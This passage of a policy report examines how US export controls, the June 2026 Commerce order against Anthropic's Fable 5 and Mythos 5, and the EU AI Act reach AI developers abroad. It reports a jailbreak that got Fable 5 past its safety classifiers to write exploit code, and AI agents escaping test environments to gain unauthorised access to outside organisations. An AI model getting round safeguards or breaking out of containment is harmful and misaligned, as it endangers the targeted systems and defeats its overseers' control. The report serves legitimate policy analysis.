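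### The guidance on Ascend chips

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also published guidance on Huawei's Ascend processors, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. The guidance relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to deal in an item if they know that making or moving it broke the export regulations. BIS reasoned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D had probably been developed or produced with US technology or tools and without the necessary licence, so anyone who later used one would be handling the product of a violation.

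Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says this amounted to a ban on anyone, American or foreign, using, selling, financing or servicing the chips. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* explains that a cautious buyer had to verify that the designer had permission to send its production technology to the factory, and that the factory had permission to send the finished chip back. Huawei's customers would have trouble proving that either permission existed.

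BIS was inconsistent about how far its controls reached. Snyder (2025), in *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, reported BIS as saying that use of the chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. But the guidance itself said that such use "risks violating" the prohibition, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS issued an updated press release three days after the first. China's commerce ministry then warned that anyone who helped carry out the US measures might be breaking Chinese law.

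The guidance is probably the broadest claim of jurisdiction in the US chip rules, and among the hardest to enforce. Under it, a Chinese laboratory that trains a model in China on a Chinese chip would be violating American law. The risk of losing access to Nvidia chips could deter a cloud company in the Gulf that also buys them, but a laboratory that uses Ascend chips because it cannot get Nvidia's has little access left to lose.

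### Selling chips to China

In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on direct sales of some chips to China. It had presumed that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips, but it now decides case by case (Federal Register, 2026).

The seller's total shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half its shipments to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must name remote users in China and seven other places.

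The relaxation applies only to chips exported to China. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a subsidiary in another country, BIS still applies a presumption of denial.

BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show how many arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, reportedly pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections (Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026).

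Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data centre products to China in the third quarter of its financial year. But on 17 November 2026 it said it was no longer shipping these chips there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### A Taiwanese chip in a Malaysian data centre

Chinese laboratories can also use advanced chips without importing them. For example, TSMC could make an AI chip in Taiwan for an American designer, a Malaysian company could install it in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and a laboratory in Hangzhou could rent time on it over the internet.

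For years, renting out computing power through the cloud did not require a US licence. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that this service was not subject to the regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese customer could therefore use a chip in another country even if sending that chip to China required a licence.

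BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send the chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The table applies these rules to the example.

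| Step | Is a US licence necessary? |
|---|---|
| TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and delivers it to the American designer | Normally no, although the chip is already under the US regulations |
| The chip goes to the Malaysian company's data centre | Yes, because of the destination |
| The chip goes instead to a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a US company | Not because of the destination, if the exporter files reports; yes if the supplier knows that the centre will serve Chinese companies above the threshold |
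| The Hangzhou laboratory rents computing power below the threshold | No separate licence for the rental |
| The laboratory rents more than the threshold | Yes; the duty falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer |
| The laboratory copies its trained weights to China | Normally no, since BIS has deleted the entry for model weights |

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 15,832, so the threshold is equal to about 760 H200 chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model in 2024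 on 2,048 chips of similar speed, so a training run of that size would need a licence.

A laboratory could try to stay below the threshold by renting from several data centres, but BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to share work as a single system. Splitting a large training run across separate sites would be difficult because its chips need to exchange data constantly. The work of answering users' requests would be easier to split, because each site can run its own copy of the model.

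The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see. An operator would have to know whether a Chinese customer was really using the chips for that purpose.

The operator's duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre begins with local customers and later takes on a large Chinese one, the operator needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS also suggests in the rule that some earlier arrangements were illegal, a view Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

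The rule therefore puts a legal duty on a Malaysian company for what it does in Malaysia. BIS cannot inspect the building unless Malaysia agrees, but it can stop the next shipment of chips, put the operator on the Entity List and penalise the Malaysian government. BIS says it will consider measures against countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system.

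### Data centres that American companies run abroad

If an American company ran the Malaysian data centre, the US government could act more directly by regulating the company as a US national. It could then control chips that are already installed, for which export controls on new chips come too late.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often this would be possible. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value. Among projects reported to involve AI, US companies operated 27% by number and 56% by value. Chinese companies operated 8% of all projects and 5% of the value.

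These estimates are rough because the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing power, could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, and probably missed many Chinese ones. Their data also ends in 2024, before much of the current building boom. But the study suggests that a country can pay for a data centre on its own soil and still depend on a company that must obey US law.

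### Signs of effect and of leakage

Tests of finished models give some indirect evidence of what the controls achieve. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes compared the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with those of leading US closed models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). On 41 recent software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Kimi K3 broke all the way through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest US models did so in six or seven.

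Export controls may explain only part of the gap. Despite the controls, a Chinese developer has built and published a model that can sometimes take over a weakly defended network. If the controls are meant to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, slowing Chinese laboratories only delays their spread.

There are also signs of large leaks in the controls. Megaspeed, a company under investigation in Singapore, reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Members of Congress are examining whether US officials mishandled the case (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*). The $12 billion covers all the deals, so it is only an upper limit on the value of the chips that leaked through them.

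### China's rare-earth rules

China has copied the method. It dominates the refining of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to ship certain goods from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. This *de minimis* threshold is far below the American 25%. The ministry also claimed control over goods made abroad with Chinese rare-earth technology, its version of a foreign direct product rule.

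The rules mentioned AI directly. The ministry would decide case by case whether to license materials used to make the most advanced chips, or to develop AI with potential military uses. An American chip made in Taiwan could in principle have needed permission from both Washington and Beijing.

In November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce, China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026. Unless Beijing has extended the suspension, the rules are back in force. The truce did not cover the licences China had required since April 2025 for exporting seven rare earths from its own territory.

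The episode suggests that the United States is not the only country that can use export controls to reach foreign companies. Any state that controls an input with no good substitute can make rules for foreigners who need it. It can also retaliate, which makes every new US control riskier for the United States.

### Could a licence require safety tests?

Export licences already include conditions that foreigners must meet. A Chinese buyer of H200 chips must control who uses them remotely. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes how, since October 2024, foreign data centres have been able to get approval in advance by meeting standards for physical security and cybersecurity. BIS could try to add a condition about AI safety, such as barring anyone from using the chips to train a frontier model unless an outside body tests the model for dangerous abilities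 before release.

The statute probably allows this. It lets BIS require licences "or other authorizations" and take other lawful action needed to carry out the act. A condition aimed at biological weapons or cyberattacks would fit the act's national security and foreign policy purposes, but one aimed at biased or misleading chatbots would be harder to justify.

Checking compliance would be harder than writing the condition. A laboratory in Texas can count chips and measure their speed before they leave the country. But no one can test a model until it has been trained, and by then the chips are abroad, where US officials cannot inspect freely. BIS could still refuse later shipments, and a data centre operator could watch for very large training runs. However, the buyer has less reason to cooperate once it has all the chips it needs.

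A safety condition works only if the seller is willing to supply a developer that meets it, but US policy towards Chinese laboratories is largely meant to hold them back. A laboratory that expects a refusal whatever it does has no reason to accept tests. Conditions look more promising for developers in friendly countries. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, so most of these developers depend on American supply and can expect to get it. The ZTE settlement shows that even a Chinese company may accept close supervision if it has no alternative, but Huawei has been building an alternative since then.

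### The controls applied to developers A to D

Developer A, the US company, needs licences to send controlled chips or technology to many countries. Under the November 2026 rule, it can equip its own data centres in Malaysia and the other four countries without a licence, provided the exporter files reports. The Commerce Department has also used export controls to restrict access to a running model, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

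How much export controls restrict B, the foreign company with American customers or assets, depends largely on where it has its headquarters. A French developer can buy advanced chips fairly freely and train what it likes with them, but a Chinese developer faces restrictions wherever it builds. If B breaks the rules, the US government can collect a fine from its American assets.

C relies on chips or cloud services under US control, so these controls affect it more than any executive order on safety would. It may never deal with BIS, because its suppliers and data centre operators must apply for the licence. C learns the result when they deliver or refuse. For now, the decision depends mainly on C's nationality and its other customers or uses, and hardly at all on whether it trains its models safely.

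D has no US ties, so although BIS may consider its Chinese chips illegal, the agency has no shipment to stop and no property to seize. The regulations also do not reach D's release of open weights, because they generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain freely.

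## What did the June 2026 order to Anthropic show?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to decide who could use an AI model, which it had never done before. That evening Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world. The department's letter affected users everywhere within hours because it went to an American company. For the same reason, it did nothing about models that foreign developers make, so the episode is consistent with the argument that a US order cannot bind people abroad.

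### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic made them strict enough to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error.

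Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past some of these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, except lawful permanent residents, so it applied to some of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive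 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and no reliable way to check its customers' nationality. It turned the models off for everyone and left its older ones running. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this cut off the British government's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the two models. The order therefore interrupted an ally's work on measuring the security risk it was meant to reduce.

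Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks negotiating with officials. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back for users worldwide the next day.

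In return, Anthropic had made three promises, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists from Lutnick's final letter: to detect and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. He set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

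Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, though it stops more harmless coding requests as well. The company offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power to test them.

### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a published rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, usually about particular customers in China whose work might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Public restrictions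 often follow. The letter to Anthropic named no customer and covered every foreigner.

The order could cover foreigners in California because of the deemed export rule. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Suppose an American chip company shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer who works in its Texas office on a temporary visa. Legally, the company has exported the designs to India even though nothing has left Texas, and the company, not the engineer, needs the licence.

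### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act and on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations.

The statutory provision covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls on them, including "by informing a person that a license is required", according to the text published by GovInfo. Congress therefore expressly allowed the secretary to impose these controls by letter. But the provision applies to technology that the government has already identified through a separate process. That process must include a public comment period, even though BIS is generally exempt from such consultation.

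In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had followed the process. The two models had been on the market for three days when he acted, which left no time for a public consultation about them. The department might argue that it had identified a broader class of technology earlier. No court had interpreted the power in a case like this. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

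Section 744.22(b) lets BIS demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared this would happen. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear a factual basis, but objects to the breadth of the remedy because nobody had used the provision to require licences for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

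The regulation names particular countries even though almost any export can be passed on from one country to another. This weakens a reply the department could have made, that a ban limited to a few countries wouldn't stop a customer in Toronto from passing answers on to someone in Moscow.

### Is using a model an export?

Even if the government could control the models as technology, it had to show that letting someone use them over the internet counts as exporting them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between controlling a model's weights, controlling its dangerous outputs and controlling all access to it. He finds the legal case plausible overall but thinks it is far from clear that remote use is an export.

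Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but Anthropic's customers never receive them. So a control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them. As Rozenshtein points out, it might have locked out researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak.

Outputs are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify as technology, but help with a tax form would not. An order based on this theory would have to identify the controlled items and the outputs that relate to them. Lutnick's letter identified neither and required a licence for the models as a whole.

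The theory that all access is an export conflicts with BIS's earlier advice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied heavily on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. A Fable 5 customer sends a prompt and receives a reply, without seeing the model's weights, design or code.

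Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code it can run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving the same person the object code is not, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct some of the source from it. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of copying a model through its answers should make giving access to the model one.

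The government's best argument is still that developers can copy a model's abilities by using its answers. In a practice called distillation, a developer collects huge numbers of replies from one model and trains another on them, which passes on some of the first model's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this with its models. The argument would support limits on automated bulk use by rival developers much more strongly than a ban on a Canadian lawyer who asks for help with a contract.

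Critics of the letter also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. They infer that BIS lacked this power, or the House would have had no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that an agency may already have.

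Sanctions law was another possible route, since the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under IEEPA. But IEEPA has the exception for informational materials, which Anthropic or its customers could have invoked, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The government's account

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order at the time. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that made a cyberweapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

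Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, defended the decision before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted it, he said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He indicated that the technical assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body for AI. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Those departments do review export licence applications, so an application made under the letter would have received wider review than the decision to require a licence.

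Anthropic disputed the facts. When it tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could also write the one piece of exploit code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic had the most to gain from its own tests, but they concern a specific claim that the government could have rebutted by publishing its own results. The government has not publicly explained why it treated Fable 5 differently from models that could do the same things.

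The lack of a full public explanation for the order encouraged speculation about other motives. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since early 2026 over its refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions both this dispute and a rumour that Anthropic had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission. The public evidence does not establish how much either influenced the order.

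In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving a government the power to stop a release, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. It objected that a private letter met none of those conditions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, made a similar criticism of setting policy by letter.

A congressman also asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward for the voluntary review under Order 14409. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's procedure. His answer meant that American developers could face a penalty for skipping the review, though the order itself sets none.

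### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the letter in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, who could not have used Fable 5 without a licence even if Anthropic had kept the model running for Americans.

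Legion filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to strike down the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend the order in the meantime. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials.

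The controls ended a week later, and Legion dropped the case once its access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers at the firm, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

So no court has decided whether remote use of a model is an export, and BIS can still send another letter on the same theory. The same thing could easily happen again, because a developer losing revenue every day has good reason to settle within weeks, before a judge can rule, and once it settles, its customers have little left to sue over. HSF Kramer concluded that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation.

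### How people abroad reacted

Foreign developers saw a chance to advertise their own models. On 13 June the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and promoted it as one that any business could download and run regardless of borders. The next day, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free of the risk of export controls. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents all three announcements as responses to the shutdown. The marketing may have been a response, but models of this kind take too long to train for Z.ai and Rio to have started work on theirs after Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

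There is much less evidence that customers switched suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its leading models in 2026. Most of that period came before the shutdown, and lower prices or better models could explain much of the increase. Measuring the order's effect would require comparing usage just before and after 12 June, ideally separating American customers from foreign ones. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, asserts that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, but he gives no figures.

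The political effect is easier to see. Froman compares American control over frontier models with China's control over magnets, and says other countries must now choose between building on the best models, which they could lose at any time, and using domestic and open models, many of them Chinese, that are a step behind. Woodward and Rogoyski call access to frontier models a privilege that the producing state can withdraw without regard to alliances, and point out that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy. They do not think most states can train their own frontier models, and they recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open models in reserve.

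The next order might fall more heavily on foreigners than the first one did. HSF Kramer noticed that, while the controls were in force, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about citizenship and nationality. If the company can sort its users, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off foreigners and leaving American customers connected. That would cause less disruption in the US and give fewer American companies a reason to complain.

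### American models abroad and foreign models

Lutnick's letter imposed a legal duty on Anthropic, a US company on US territory. Foreign customers lost a service, but the letter did not require them to do anything. A business in Paris that had built a product on Fable 5 could switch to another model the same evening without breaking American law.

The order placed no new duties on foreign developers either. Moonshot did not have to add a classifier to Kimi K2.7, report misuse to the US government or submit its next model for testing, although by Anthropic's account Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. Someone who wanted help with those flaws could have got it from Kimi K2.7 throughout the eighteen days. The shutdown did more to limit access to abilities that only Mythos 5 had, because no foreign model offered them, but that kind of protection lasts only until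 foreign developers catch up.

It also depended on the models being closed. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people abroad would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived.

The settlement produced safety commitments that may also benefit Anthropic's foreign users, because the company serves the same model with the same safeguards at home and abroad. An American order can therefore make an American product safer everywhere it is sold.

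## How do other AI laws claim developers outside their borders?

Most governments could not have sent a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, because no developer of leading models has its headquarters in their territory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions in this position. None of them can license or tax the companies whose models they want to govern, but those companies want customers there. Market-access rules use this by setting conditions that a foreign firm must meet to sell or offer its product in a country.

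The EU's AI Act is the most developed example. It covers both general-purpose models and AI systems, which are products built around one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. The Act's territorial clauses treat models and systems differently.

### Offering a model, or sending its output

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to developers outside the EU mainly when they place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. This means making the product available there for the first time, and free products can count. A developer can do this by offering access over the internet or posting the weights for download.

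Article 2 also covers companies outside the EU if someone in the EU uses the output of their AI systems. According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 22*), this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the law by sending work abroad. A European company could otherwise hire a foreign firm to process data from Europe with a high-risk AI system abroad and send back only the results, and the system would never enter the EU market. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) gives the example of a European lender that relies on a credit score computed in Lagos or Nairobi.

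It is unclear how far this clause goes. The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article requires only that the output be used there. Under the article's wording, a firm in Nairobi might come under the Act because a client forwarded its report to Berlin without telling the firm. The firm could not count on the narrower reading, because recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles.

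The output clause also mentions only AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* says it covers general-purpose models too, but the clause's wording does not support that. A developer that trains a model and lets others build products with it is therefore subject to the model rules only if the model itself reaches the EU market. The clause has had limited effect so far because lawmakers have postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

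### A representative in the EU

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy for ten years and gives information on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

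The AI Office can send its questions to the representative's address in, say, Dublin, without a foreign government's consent. But the representative does not have to hold any of the developer's money, so the Commission might still be unable to collect a fine.

Developers that publish their weights and technical details under a free and open-source licence need no representative, unless the model poses systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's Order 14110.

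### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and information, and get access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may also "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses.

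The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. That is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear the provider's side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Other parts of the Act carry higher penalties. A company that uses AI in a banned way, for example for social scoring, risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement begins, reshaping startup compliance landscape*.

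The percentage applies to worldwide turnover, so a company with few European customers can face a fine out of proportion to its European business. If it earns 2% of its revenue in the EU, one maximum fine would exceed a year of its European sales.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns two American companies. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, had escaped test environments. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model in September.

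According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the European Commission, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external testing and how providers monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

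On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the Commission had asked whether the agents hit any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

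#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The companies' best defence is Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around ideas such as placing on the market. In his view, experts have yet to agree on what the AI Office may do about a model that its developer is still testing.

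The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Bloomberg's sources likewise thought the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's view is easier to reconcile with Article 2(8) if the developer later released the model in the EU. The developer must then be able to show that it assessed the model's risks properly, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well it did that. If the developer never released the model, it is unclear what duty it broke.

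Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The agents reached real companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they meant their tests to stay inside the laboratory. That defence would be awkward, because it would put a developer who lost control of a test in a better legal position than one who planned a test outside the laboratory.

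Separately, OpenAI's models left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required, according to Soares.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its strongest measure may come too late. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has already shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out precautions in advance, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

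### Models that never reach the EU

The Act's model rules do not cover a general-purpose model that its developer neither offers nor uses in the EU. A laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou could train a model far above the 10^25 threshold, keep it for its own engineers and have no obligations to the Commission. The rules would apply if the laboratory put a system built on the model into service at an office in Paris. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can place a model on the market by building it into its own system. The exception for purely internal use does not apply to models with systemic risk.

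Damage in Europe would not bring the laboratory under these rules either. Article 2 has no general clause based on harmful effects in the EU, although states have long claimed jurisdiction over foreign cartels on that basis. Suppose an agent under test in California broke into a hospital's network in Lyon. French prosecutors might open a case under computer-crime law, but the developer would not have placed a model on the EU market. Lawyers could try to argue that the attack was "output" used in the EU, but nobody in Lyon would have used it in any ordinary sense.

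The Act also excludes AI systems that are solely for military, defence or national security purposes. A foreign government's hacking system would therefore fall outside the Act, even if its targets were European.

### South Korea, China and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. In principle this goes further than the EU Act, since a service could affect Korean users without anyone formally launching it in Korea. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.

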